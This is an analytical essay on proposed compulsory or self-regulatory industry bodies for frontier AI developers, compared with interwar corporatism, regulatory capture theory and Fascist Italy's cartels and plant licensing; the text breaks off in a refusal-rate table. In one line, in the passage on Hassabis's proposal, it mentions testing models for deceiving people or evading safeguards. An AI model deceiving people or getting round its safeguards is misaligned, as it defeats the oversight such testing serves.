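# Compulsory industry bodies for frontier AI developers and the record of interwar corporatism

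## What corporatism, self-regulation and capture mean

A compulsory industry body is an organisation that the firms in a sector wholly or partly run, and whose rules the state requires them to follow. Several interwar dictatorships built their economies around such bodies, and similar ones regulate American stockbrokers and electricity grids today. In 2026 Google, Demis Hassabis (the chief executive of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind) and others proposed that an industry-funded body set safety standards for frontier developers, the companies whose AI models pass a given threshold of training computation or capability. Some versions would make membership compulsory.

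If the state makes AI developers join a body that writes their safety rules, there are reasons to expect the largest developers to run it. Only a handful of models meet the membership threshold that Thomas (2026) suggests in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. The companies behind them know more about the technology than most officials do, and the rules would bind their rivals as well as themselves. The same question of control arose in Fascist Italy, in Portugal, and in Austria between 1934 and 1938, where the state licensed industry associations and gave them public powers. How far those cases apply to an AI body depends on what the two arrangements have in common.

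### Corporatism

For much of the twentieth century, "corporatism" was either a slogan or an insult. The political scientist Philippe Schmitter wanted a definition that scholars could use whether or not they approved of corporatism. Because its advocates had ranged from popes to guild socialists, Schmitter (1974), in *Still the Century of Corporatism?*, set their beliefs aside and defined it by the institutions through which organised interests deal with the state. Under corporatism, these interests are organised into a "limited number of singular, compulsory, noncompetitive, hierarchically ordered and functionally differentiated categories". Each sector has one association, with no rivals, and everyone in the sector must belong to it. The state licenses or creates the association and grants it a monopoly on speaking for the sector. In return, the association accepts some control over who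 leads it and what it may demand. Schmitter contrasts this with pluralism, in which any number of voluntary associations compete without a licence.

An association with such a licence is called a recognised association. It alone may speak for, charge and bind everyone in its sector. A corporation, in the corporatist sense, is a public body that joins employers, workers and the state in one sector, not a business company. Corporatist writers emphasised corporations, but Schmitter left them out of his definition of corporatism. He argued that they rarely exist and that, where Portugal, Spain and Italy formally set them up, they "do not function as units".

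No country matches the definition perfectly, though Schmitter thought Brazil and Portugal came close. (Both had a regime called the Estado Novo, or "New State", but here the name always means Portugal's.) The democracies of Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands also match it fairly well, so Schmitter divided corporatism by its origins. In societal corporatism the single association grows from below, while in state corporatism the government imposes it. Almost every element of the definition can arise either way. An association may be the only one in its field because its competitors merged or declined, or because the state abolished them. Membership may be compulsory by decree, or only in practice, because a firm cannot manage without the association's services or the licences it issues.

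Societal corporatism goes with competitive elections and coalition governments, while state corporatism goes with a single party, elections that are absent or for show, and the repression of independent groups. Schmitter's cases of state corporatism include Fascist Italy, Portugal, and Austria under Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss.

An industry body may not be safe even if it grows from below. Schmitter lists "political cartels", which existing participants design to keep newcomers out, as one way the number of associations can become limited without any push from government. This is the danger for someone worried about dominant firms, the few largest in a sector. If the body is imposed from above, the danger is that it ends up serving the government.

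### The supervised self-regulatory organisation

A self-regulatory organisation, or SRO, is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under the supervision of a government agency, here called the supervisor. The best-known example is FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that Hassabis took FINRA as the model for an AI body. Congress has used the same form for futures trading, grid reliability and horse racing. Thomas lists the key features of an SRO as mandatory membership, industry funding and a supervisor that can direct or veto what the SRO does. The rules have the force of law for members, who can appeal a decision to the supervisor and then to a federal court.

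The overlap with Schmitter's definition is considerable. There is one body for the sector, firms must belong to it, and it exercises public power on licence from the state. The control over leaders also has a counterpart, since the supervisor in Thomas's design could veto people elected to the board. Scholars of corporatism had seen the connection by the 1980s. *Private interest government* (1985), a collection that Schmitter edited with the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck, examined whether democratic states could devolve parts of public policy to interest associations, with cases including advertising self-regulation and private accountancy regulation.

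But party rule and the banning of free trade unions were features of the dictatorships. An SRO requires neither, and an SRO of AI developers would have no workers' organisations to control. It would also have a narrower monopoly than a recognised corporatist association, which is the only body authorised to speak for its sector. An SRO only makes the sector's rules, so a brokerage that dislikes FINRA's rules can still lobby Congress, join a trade association or go to court. In Schmitter's terms, an AI SRO would be a hybrid of state and societal corporatism. Membership would be compulsory by statute, as in the state kind, but the SRO would operate in a country with elections and independent courts, as in the societal kind.

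So the interwar cases are evidence only about how firms and officials behave once a single association holds power over a sector. They are not evidence that an AI body would lead to anything like fascism.

Government supervision distinguishes an SRO from a club. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning their own standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body would be self-regulation, but not an SRO in the sense above.

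### Joining, paying and obeying

People who call a body "compulsory" may mean that firms have to join it, pay for it or obey it. These obligations often fall on different firms, and Thomas's plan separates them almost completely. American frontier developers would join and vote. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but would have no votes or board seats. Companies that deploy open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would stay outside the SRO and follow the supervisor's rules. Compute providers, which rent out processing power, would fund the SRO and pass the cost on to their customers.

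The separation matters because each obligation affects a firm's influence differently. A firm that supplies a large share of the budget has leverage even with few votes, which is one reason Thomas gives for spreading the cost so widely. A firm that must obey but cannot vote has the least protection against rules that suit its competitors.

The boundary rule decides which firms must obey the body and which may vote in it. Thomas would start by including any entity that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 floating point operations, a count of the arithmetic steps in training. The supervisor, not the SRO, would then revise the threshold, because established firms "would have an interest in setting the boundary to their own advantage".

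Boundaries also go out of date. Streeck and Kenworthy (2005), in *Theories and practices of neocorporatism*, recall the sociologist Max Weber's objection that any state built on occupational groups presupposes a static society. The faster a society changes, the more often someone has to create and abolish categories and move people between them. Weber had whole polities in mind, and a body for one industry has far fewer categories to maintain. But AI changes quickly, so someone will have to redraw the industry's boundaries often.

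### Capture

People usually trace the idea of "capture" to the economist George Stigler, although his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Industries want to use the state's power to coerce, which no firm has. They may seek subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, or help in fixing prices.

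An industry that can get favours from the state will usually prefer control of entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. He also noted that the number of licensed truck carriers had fallen, although truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates.

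Stigler's theory does not predict that the largest firms will take the biggest share of the benefits, because small firms also have political weight and so have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent. Stigler thought this pattern was typical of industries with many firms. Frontier AI has few, so small developers might lack this influence, but the example shows that evidence of capture by an industry is not enough to establish capture by its dominant firms, or the reverse.

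Later scholars have found Stigler's rule too sweeping. Even a sympathetic retrospective in ProMarket, published fifty years after the article, lists overclaiming as its most notable weakness. The most careful attempt at a replacement comes from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss. For Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, capture occurs when the regulated industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

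- state what the public interest is in the case at hand, in a form that evidence or argument could defeat
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry
- show that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move

The test is demanding. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer about to become attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the act that had recently created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission would satisfy the public's wish for supervision, while the supervision itself was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss argue that this letter, which generations of scholars have quoted as proof of capture, shows only what one interested observer expected. They consider airline regulation the American case that comes closest to meeting the test, and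 even there they find intent and action hard to prove. They accept that so strict a test may miss some real capture.

The requirement to state a public interest is especially hard to meet for dictatorships. Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests using the intent of statutes that Congress passed, the president signed and the courts upheld. Mussolini's Italy had no comparable standard, because a decree expressed what the regime wanted. For the interwar cases it makes more sense to look at what happened to consumers, smaller firms and would-be entrants, though the conclusions will be less firm.

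Industry authorship of the rules cannot by itself count as capture in an SRO, because every SRO is designed to work that way. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement, and weak when special interests have reduced the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. By this measure, a body could act entirely from its members' self-interest and still be only weakly captured, provided its rules left the public better off than having none.

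Capture can also either add rules or weaken them. Stigler had in mind rules that shut rivals out, and Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms weaken rules or get officials to enforce them less. In an AI body, the leading members might set requirements that only they can afford, or they might do as little as possible. Thomas warns that, without pressure, an SRO's best strategy is to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute "and then stop".

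A heavier burden on small firms does not prove capture either. Sam Peltzman, an economist who further developed Stigler's theory, has pointed out that worthwhile safety rules can also burden small firms more than large ones (*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, Conversable Economist, 2022). For example, large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones can. Unless the large companies brought about the rule to burden small ones, that burden is a real but unintended side effect, and the remedy may be to help small firms comply.

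Moss and Carpenter conclude that the old view that powerful incumbents inevitably capture their regulators is increasingly hard to reconcile with the evidence. They cite, among other changes, a steep decline in the number of regulators devoted to a single industry. A body for frontier AI developers would be such a regulator, so this change offers limited reassurance here.

### State control and paper bodies

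Capture is different from two other ways an industry body can fail. In the first, the state runs the body. Streeck and Kenworthy describe the associations of the dictatorships as "transmission belts of a governing party", and say that the party soon took over the councils and syndicates that were supposed to hold ultimate authority. An industry may gain or lose under this arrangement, but it is not in charge. Democracies face a milder form of this risk. Thomas observes that any supervisor of an AI body will be open to political control now that the US president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will.

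A body can also exist mainly on paper. It has a statute and perhaps a building, but decisions are still made in ministries, cartels or private meetings. Schmitter's remark about corporations that did not function as units describes this failure. Portugal's chamber of functional representatives, which had no authority to decide anything, was also an example of it.

These failures can overlap with capture. Olney valued the railroad commission because it looked like supervision and did little. Corrosive capture occurs when firms deliberately weaken a body, not when the government simply never built it. Likewise, a ministry that controls an association may itself be doing what the largest firms want. Identifying capture requires knowing who made the important decisions and at whose urging, which the surviving records do not always show.

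Scholars also disagree, for a related reason, about how long corporatism lasted. Streeck and Kenworthy write that no corporatist order survived more than a few years. Schmitter, writing while Portugal's regime was still in power, saw no evidence that corporatist systems were shorter-lived than pluralist ones. They can both be right if Schmitter was counting all the associations that survived, and Streeck and Kenworthy only those that governed.

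### Questions for each case

The cases differ in country, decade and purpose, so comparing them requires asking the same things of each:

- Who had to join, who had to pay, and who had to obey without having joined?
- Who drew the boundary, and could the members redraw it?
- Who voted, and did votes follow size?
- Who supervised the body, and could that supervisor change or reject its rules?
- What did the state delegate? Power over prices or over permission to build a factory offers firms more obvious rewards than power over a safety standard.
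- What happened to small firms and new entrants?
- What would probably have happened without the body?

The hardest question to answer is what would have happened without the industry body, and it is easy to skip. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is "virtually certain to succeed". Between the wars, large firms often grew larger in countries both with and without corporatist institutions. A sector that was already forming cartels before the state intervened might have ended up under the control of the same few firms anyway.

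## The 2026 proposals for a body of frontier AI developers

The five main proposals for an AI industry body in 2026 settled some of these questions in detail and left others open. Mark Thomas designed a supervised SRO in two articles, the first in April, when he was a Harvard law student, and the second in July. In June Google proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. In July Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test models before release. News also emerged that month of a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, for a regulator reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). By September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, with no government supervisor. All five proposals borrow from FINRA, but they differ over what, if anything, companies would have to do.

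### From a law student's article to a Treasury plan

Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that rules must be compulsory because competition keeps companies from testing their models enough on their own. A company that tests for longer releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next round of computing. As examples, Thomas cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee because it saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and OpenAI, which cut the time it spent on testing before release. If all competitors had to follow the same rules, none would be at a disadvantage for following them, and a statute could exempt the companies' cooperation from antitrust law.

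The case for a price cartel has the same form, because each firm keeps to the agreed price only if it trusts the others to do so. Here the companies would agree on tests instead of prices, so it matters a great deal what the body's rules are allowed to cover.

In April Thomas wanted a new federal agency to recognise the Frontier Model Forum, an association that already included every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI. Each member would pay fees and hold a seat on the board. By July Thomas had changed most of this plan and wanted the developers to elect the industry governors jointly, because giving each firm a seat would make it easier for one of them to push through rules that suited it alone. Independent governors, with no material business tie to a member firm, would outnumber the industry governors by two or three. A charge on compute providers would fund the body. Its supervisor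 would develop from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models.

Meanwhile, the government was regulating ad hoc. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the interventions excessive. A standing body with published tests would at least be more predictable, which helps explain why developers who might have resisted regulation a year earlier were now drafting it.

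Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) links to Thomas's April article and, like it, proposes a private body that the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. This body, FARO, would at first mostly check procedures. Each developer would write and publish its own safety framework, and an outside auditor would report every year on whether the company had followed it. The auditor would work from a standard set of documents, the company could fix problems before the report became final, and FARO would receive the report in confidence. Audits of the models themselves might come later, after FARO had adopted technical standards.

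Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* puts testing first. The proposed standards body would develop the assessments, working with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on those that bear on national security. It would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Developers would help to devise the tests at first. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

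Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies "if deemed necessary". This is the broadest power in any of the five proposals and the closest to a cartel's control over output.

The administration's plan became public a few days later. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes an independent regulator under the SEC that would give both Silicon Valley and Wall Street a larger role in setting safety standards. Banks and brokers worried about what AI could do to their cybersecurity, so they would have had a say as buyers of AI, alongside the companies that make it. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear what the regulator would test, who would pay for it, or how closely the SEC would supervise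 it. Thomas points out that the SEC has unmatched experience of overseeing SROs but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

### How the companies came to go on alone

Hassabis's essay won public praise from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Musk. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, White House officials drafted an executive order to set up a public-private AI regulator. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the stall to insufficient support inside the administration. Both explanations may be true, and it is hard to tell from outside how much the two executives' opposition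 mattered.

The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further. The three were already in talks, which The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* places before 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. SAFA would therefore have no government supervisor, though this was not the founders' first choice. Because officials had encouraged the founders to proceed, SAFA is, in Schmitter's terms, growing from below with encouragement from above.

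SAFA's planned work is fairly modest. It would support outside testing of models before deployment, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require, and certify auditors. 李 reports that the working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this, but some members doubted that it had the resources. The group had discussed candidates for the leading posts, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, but had not approached everyone on its list.

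The founders hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of 6 December 2026, no launch had been reported.

By then the White House had its own agreement. On 29 September, Meta and Nvidia joined Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in signing a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, submit to independent audits and have a board committee review their progress. Duball found no enforcement mechanism for these promises (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called the commitment "morally binding". He also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

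The accord gained deadlines in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them: each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord has no staff or rulebook and is not an industry body, but it creates work that one could do. If SAFA certifies auditors, it will decide who is qualified to carry out the audits that six companies have already promised the president they will pay for.

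### The terms side by side

The table gives the July version of Thomas's SRO and leaves out the September accord.

| | Supervised SRO | FARO | Frontier AI Standards Body | Body under the SEC | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | US developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations | Developers of frontier models | No membership described | Not public | Nobody; membership rules undecided |
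| Who must comply | Members and foreign developers; deployers of open-weight models follow the supervisor's rules | Members | At first nobody; later, anyone deploying a frontier model in the US | Not public | Nobody |
| Who draws the boundary | The supervisor | A federal standards institute or FARO, after a start at 10^26 | The body itself | Not public | SAFA itself |
| Board | Majority of independent governors; members elect the rest | Independent directors and industry representatives, in unstated proportions | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Not public | Not settled |
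| Funding | Charge on compute providers | Industry | Mostly industry | Undecided | Not public |
| Supervisor | Agency built from CAISI | A federal agency, such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy | Federal oversight, agency unnamed | SEC | None |
| Sanctions | Extra tests and closer monitoring from the SRO; suspension of models and large fines from the supervisor | Not specified | Later, exclusion from the US market | Not public | Not set out |

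Only Thomas has filled in every row. The blanks left by the other proposals matter most for sanctions, because a body that cannot punish a large member depends on that member's goodwill, whatever its statute says about compulsion.

### What companies would have to do

Thomas wants a statute that makes membership compulsory for American developers above the threshold. Their models, including those they use only internally, would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment.

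Google's proposal comes close to this. A company would become a member of FARO by developing a frontier model, and the bodies that Google cites as precedents all write binding rules for their members. But Google does not say whether a developer could refuse to join, or what would happen if it did.

Under Hassabis's plan, developers could at first choose to submit a new model for testing up to 30 days before its launch. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide whether the tests worked, or which law would make them binding.

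The second stage is close to entry licensing, a requirement to get permission before opening or expanding a business. A new company could still raise money, hire researchers and train a model without permission, but it could not sell the result in the world's richest market. Thomas's SRO would impose much the same condition from the day it opened. This feature of both plans deserves the most scrutiny because Stigler thought control of entry was the favour industries most wanted from the state, though neither author proposes it as a favour to the industry.

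now財經's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* describes SAFA's standards as voluntary. But as Schmitter observed, an association can be compulsory in practice if firms cannot do without its services. If large customers or government departments began to require audits by SAFA-certified auditors, developers would have little choice but to deal with SAFA.

Hassabis and Thomas also both propose voluntary rules that could later become law. Thomas suggests that, before Congress passes a statute, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, exempt from antitrust liability. Federal agencies could then buy only from companies that met the resulting standards. Participants would gain "first-mover advantage in setting norms likely to persist through formal recognition".

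Thomas offers this as an incentive to join. It also means the companies that take part during a voluntary period may write many of the rules that later bind everyone else. Congress would be free to write new rules, but it would be under pressure to adopt the existing ones, which the largest developers would already follow.

### Who decides what counts as frontier

Thomas and Hassabis disagree most sharply about the boundary rule. Hassabis would have the standards body choose a set of benchmarks, fix the scores that make a model "Frontier-class" and update both regularly. Thomas would have the supervisor set the threshold, with the SRO only giving advice. Google would start with a threshold of 10^26 operations and later replace it with a test of how much a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its proposal leaves open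 whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, or FARO would make that change, so it does not settle the question on which Thomas and Hassabis differ.

The boundary matters more in Thomas's design, where it determines who votes and who bears the cost, than in Hassabis's, where it determines only whose models the body tests. Startups and universities whose models fall below the boundary would be exempt, but small developers could not fully rely on this exemption because the standards body would also decide where the boundary is.

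A newcomer would also find a compute threshold easier to plan around than a benchmark threshold, because a company can work out before training whether it will use 10^26 operations, but can't know its model's benchmark scores until it has spent the money to train it. Benchmarks are the better guide to danger, however, and all three authors want to move towards measuring capability.

### Bound without a vote

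Under Thomas's plan, foreign developers would have to obey rules they had no part in making. Cloud hosts, resellers and other companies in the United States could not offer a closed foreign model until the SRO had certified it. A foreign developer would therefore need approval from a body in which its American competitors elected almost half the board.

Thomas gives three reasons for this. Foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances that some of the testing would require. Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on rules for models that Americans use. Foreign companies already list their shares on American stock exchanges under rules they did not help write.

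The first two reasons are strong for Chinese companies but weaker for companies from close allies, such as Canada's Cohere. In September Cohere's chief executive accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and wrote that the real dispute was over who writes the guardrails and "whose interests the rules are protecting". The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes the accusation as a response to the companies' plans for self-regulation. Even under Thomas's more carefully supervised design, Cohere would have no vote if one of its models crossed the threshold.

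Companies that deploy open-weight models would have no vote either, but they would be less exposed to their competitors because the supervisor would write their rules. The supervisor would test open-weight models at public expense and keep a registry of those it approved, and companies could deploy only models on the registry. Each company would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards. Anyone who wanted to fix and resubmit a failed model would pay for the second test.

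Only Hassabis would reserve board seats for open-source representatives. SAFA's planners do not expect its first round of assessments to cover Meta or many of the open-source developers, though its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Exemption saves them some money now, but it may also leave them with no part in writing the standards. Some people in the industry told The Information they feared this.

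### A government regulator instead

The main alternative is an ordinary government agency. Amodei wants one like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block model releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Altman has proposed an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies. Within the United States, OpenAI's June blueprint would strengthen CAISI, write several state AI laws into federal law and then stop the states from adding more, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

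Both companies are nevertheless helping to plan SAFA, perhaps because it is the only option that needs nobody else's consent. Their public positions may also be stronger than what they would accept in a statute. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and thought it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

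Thomas concedes that Congress could give a government agency every advantage of an SRO, including high salaries, industry funding, quick procedures and industry experts on its committees. But a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, and Congress does not let civil servants earn that. The argument for an SRO over an agency therefore depends largely on the prediction that Congress will refuse to give an agency these advantages.

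Many advocacy groups would rather Congress tried to establish government regulation. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked that any law empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards.

By December there were three serious proposals in Congress, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

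- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make models meet standards that the government sets, and allow CAISI to limit how fast capabilities grow.

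The FRONTIER and MONITOR acts both rely on independent private organisations to do the testing, and only the SAFE AI Act has the government do it directly. Under these plans, unlike in an SRO, the developers would not collectively write the rules.

None of the three is law, and Trump was still opposing federal legislation when the companies signed the September accord. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt models, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. SAFA's founders hope to start work well before then.

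## Fascist Italy: recognised associations, cartels and plant licences

Fascist Italy applied entry licensing far more broadly than Thomas or Hassabis would apply it to AI models. From 1933 anyone who wanted to build or enlarge a plant in a long list of industries needed the state's permission. Until 1937 a commission of mostly officials advised on each application. From 1938 committees with more industry representatives than officials advised instead. Yearly counts of applications and refusals survive for both periods, so we can check whether refusals rose once established companies had the majority, although other things changed in those years too.

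### One association for each category

The regime started with labour relations. A law of 3 April 1926, which Alfredo Rocco drafted, allowed the state to recognise only one association of employers and one of workers in each category of production. To be recognised, an association had to prove its competence, good moral behaviour and "sound national loyalty" (Gagliardi 2016, *The corporatism of Fascist Italy between words and reality*). Only Fascist unions qualified on the workers' side. The law also banned strikes and lockouts.

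The Charter of Labour, a declaration of principles from April 1927, stated that organisation was free but that the recognised association's dues and collective contracts bound everyone in the category. A manufacturer could therefore refuse to join the employers' association and still owe it dues and be bound by its contracts.

Workers lost far more than employers did under the 1926 law, though it looked even-handed. The largest unions, which had been close to the Socialist and Communist parties, lost any right to bargain. Industrial employers already had a single organisation, the Confederation of Industry, or Confindustria, so they lost little from the limit of one association per category. Schneider (1936), in *The Fascist Government of Italy*, notes that Confindustria had "quietly become" the General Fascist Confederation of Industry. Under its new name it resisted the Fascist unions even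 more stubbornly than the landowners did.

Gagliardi concludes that the employers' organisations kept their independence and bargaining power, while the unions lost both. Union leaders drew their authority from the state, not from their members, and the regime kept them out of the workplace. The leaders turned instead to social insurance, where they won improvements that partly made up for wage cuts.

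The joint bodies of employers and workers took much longer to appear. The regime created a Ministry of Corporations in 1926, but the National Council of Corporations, a sort of economic parliament with more than 130 members, opened only in 1930. The 22 corporations, each covering one sector, followed in 1934. In 1939 a Chamber of Fasces and Corporations replaced the Chamber of Deputies. Mussolini had authority over all these bodies.

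### What the corporations decided

The National Council could issue binding economic rules. It issued two, one on the sale of milk in Rome and one on the legal relationship between insurance companies and their agents. When banks and large manufacturers began to fail in the early 1930s, the government rescued them through new agencies that had nothing to do with the corporations. Anti-Fascist writers of the time, among them Gaetano Salvemini, Carlo Rosselli and Angelo Tasca, dismissed the system with words such as "bluff" and "great swindle". Williamson's *Varieties of corporatism* also calls it "in some respects a paper empire", though one that became a substantial part of the regime.

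Gagliardi thinks the verdict of failure overlooks what the corporations did day to day. They drew up plans for national self-sufficiency in their sectors. They gave banks and their customers a place to state their demands before the banking reform of 1936. They also assessed requests to import raw materials, set up cartels and open factories. Assessing these requests gave them more influence over individual companies than their power to make rules did, because companies that wanted permits had to deal with the corporations that advised on them.

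### Compulsory cartels

A price cartel has two weaknesses even if its members trust one another. Companies that stay outside can sell more at the higher price, and that price attracts newcomers. A law of 16 June 1932 addressed the first weakness by allowing compulsory consortia, as Italians called their cartels, among companies in the same line of business. The licensing law came seven months later and gave the government a way to keep newcomers out. The Camera dei deputati's *La disciplina degli impianti industriali in Italia*, an official inquiry from just after the Second World War, links the two laws.

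According to Gagliardi, the state needed trade associations to help its administrators run the cartel policy or to stand in for them, and the corporative bodies managed the setting up of consortia. Companies therefore helped arrange, through their association, the cartels that would bind them. Cartels, licences and tariffs together protected companies already in the market, including the least efficient.

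However, most industrial countries promoted cartels during the Depression, so Italy's cartels are weak evidence about corporatism. According to Gagliardi, Italy was distinctive in giving employers' and workers' representatives an official role in running the policy. The licensing law is a better test of how employers used that role, because the post-war inquiry counted the results.

### Getting permission to build

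The law of 12 January 1933 let the government require a licence for new or larger plants in any industry it chose. The government argued that the state had just paid to rescue banks that had lent too much to industry, and that preventing surplus factories would be cheaper than paying for them later. Mussolini, then also minister of corporations, gave a slightly different reason, that even in a depression there was always some industry that "does not voluntarily slow down but actually feeds on the crisis" (quoted in Time's *Italy Feeding on Depression*). By his account, the law was aimed at companies that were doing well.

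While the bill was still in draft, critics objected that it would freeze industry in its existing shape and might give a few large groups a monopoly. Gino Olivetti, an industrialist who sat in the corporative bodies, told the Chamber that cartels and trusts end up harming industry when they dull the spirit of progress, but insisted that this was not the bill's purpose.

The first list of licensed industries, in May 1933, included metals, chemicals, artificial fibres, sugar, glass, cement, paper, rubber, ships and buttons. A longer list in April 1937 added cotton, typewriters and taximeters, and in 1939 the government added machine tools, printing and shoes.

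An applicant first applied to the local office of the corporative inspectorate, the ministry's field service. The application had to describe the products, the capital, the machinery and whether it was Italian-made, the raw materials, the workforce, the planned output and the prospects of selling it. The inspectorate investigated and sent the file to the ministry with its comments.

The ministry then consulted the employers' and workers' organisations. Confindustria's opinion carried particular weight, and it investigated applications itself through its national trade associations and provincial branches. An applicant's future competitors could therefore comment on its plans, and probably learned a good deal about them. The workers' confederation normally approved applications without considering their merits, because any new plant might create jobs, so it rarely acted as a counterweight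 to Confindustria.

The file then went to the advisory body. Until 1937 this was a commission that the inquiry calls purely bureaucratic, although Confindustria and the workers' confederation each had a representative on it. The other members came from the ministries of corporations, finance, public works and agriculture, the state railways and the defence commission. In 1937 the government gave the task to the corporations, which worked through committees from 1938. Officials still attended and were supposed to protect the general interest, but the industry's representatives outnumbered them. The ministry also kept consulting the trade associations beforehand, so employers now gave their opinion twice.

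The minister made the decision. The ministry published its decrees in batches in the official gazette, which had reached the tenth list by 19 December 1934 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 1934). The whole procedure usually took three or four months.

It was not entirely clear what needed a licence. The ministry came to demand one even for replacing a worn-out machine, arguing that a better machine might double or triple output. The Camera dei deputati inquiry held that neither the letter nor the spirit of the law allowed this. In 1939 the corporation for metals and engineering asked a committee to settle some general criteria. After some argument, the committee agreed that a company could switch to a different product without a licence if it kept the same equipment. But it could agree only to decide case by case on technical improvements, new patents in sectors with spare capacity and the importance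 of jobs. The ministry might allow one company to make a product and refuse another in the same sector, sometimes because of political interference and sometimes because the criteria had changed in between.

### Refusals before and after 1938

Between 1933 and 1942 the ministry granted 6,412 of 11,147 applications. The table gives the Camera dei deputati figures by year.

| Year | Applications decided | Refused | Main advisers |
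|---|---|---|---|
| 1933–34 | 647 | 35.1% | Officials |
| 1935 | 764 | 23.0% | Officials |
| 1936 | 865 | 25.7% | Officials |
| 1937 | 886 | 14.3% | Officials |
| 1938 | 1,500 | 27.6% | Industry representatives |
| 1939 | 1,761 | 37.1% | Industry representatives |
| 1940 | 1,142 | 47.0% | Industry representatives; wartime freeze from June |
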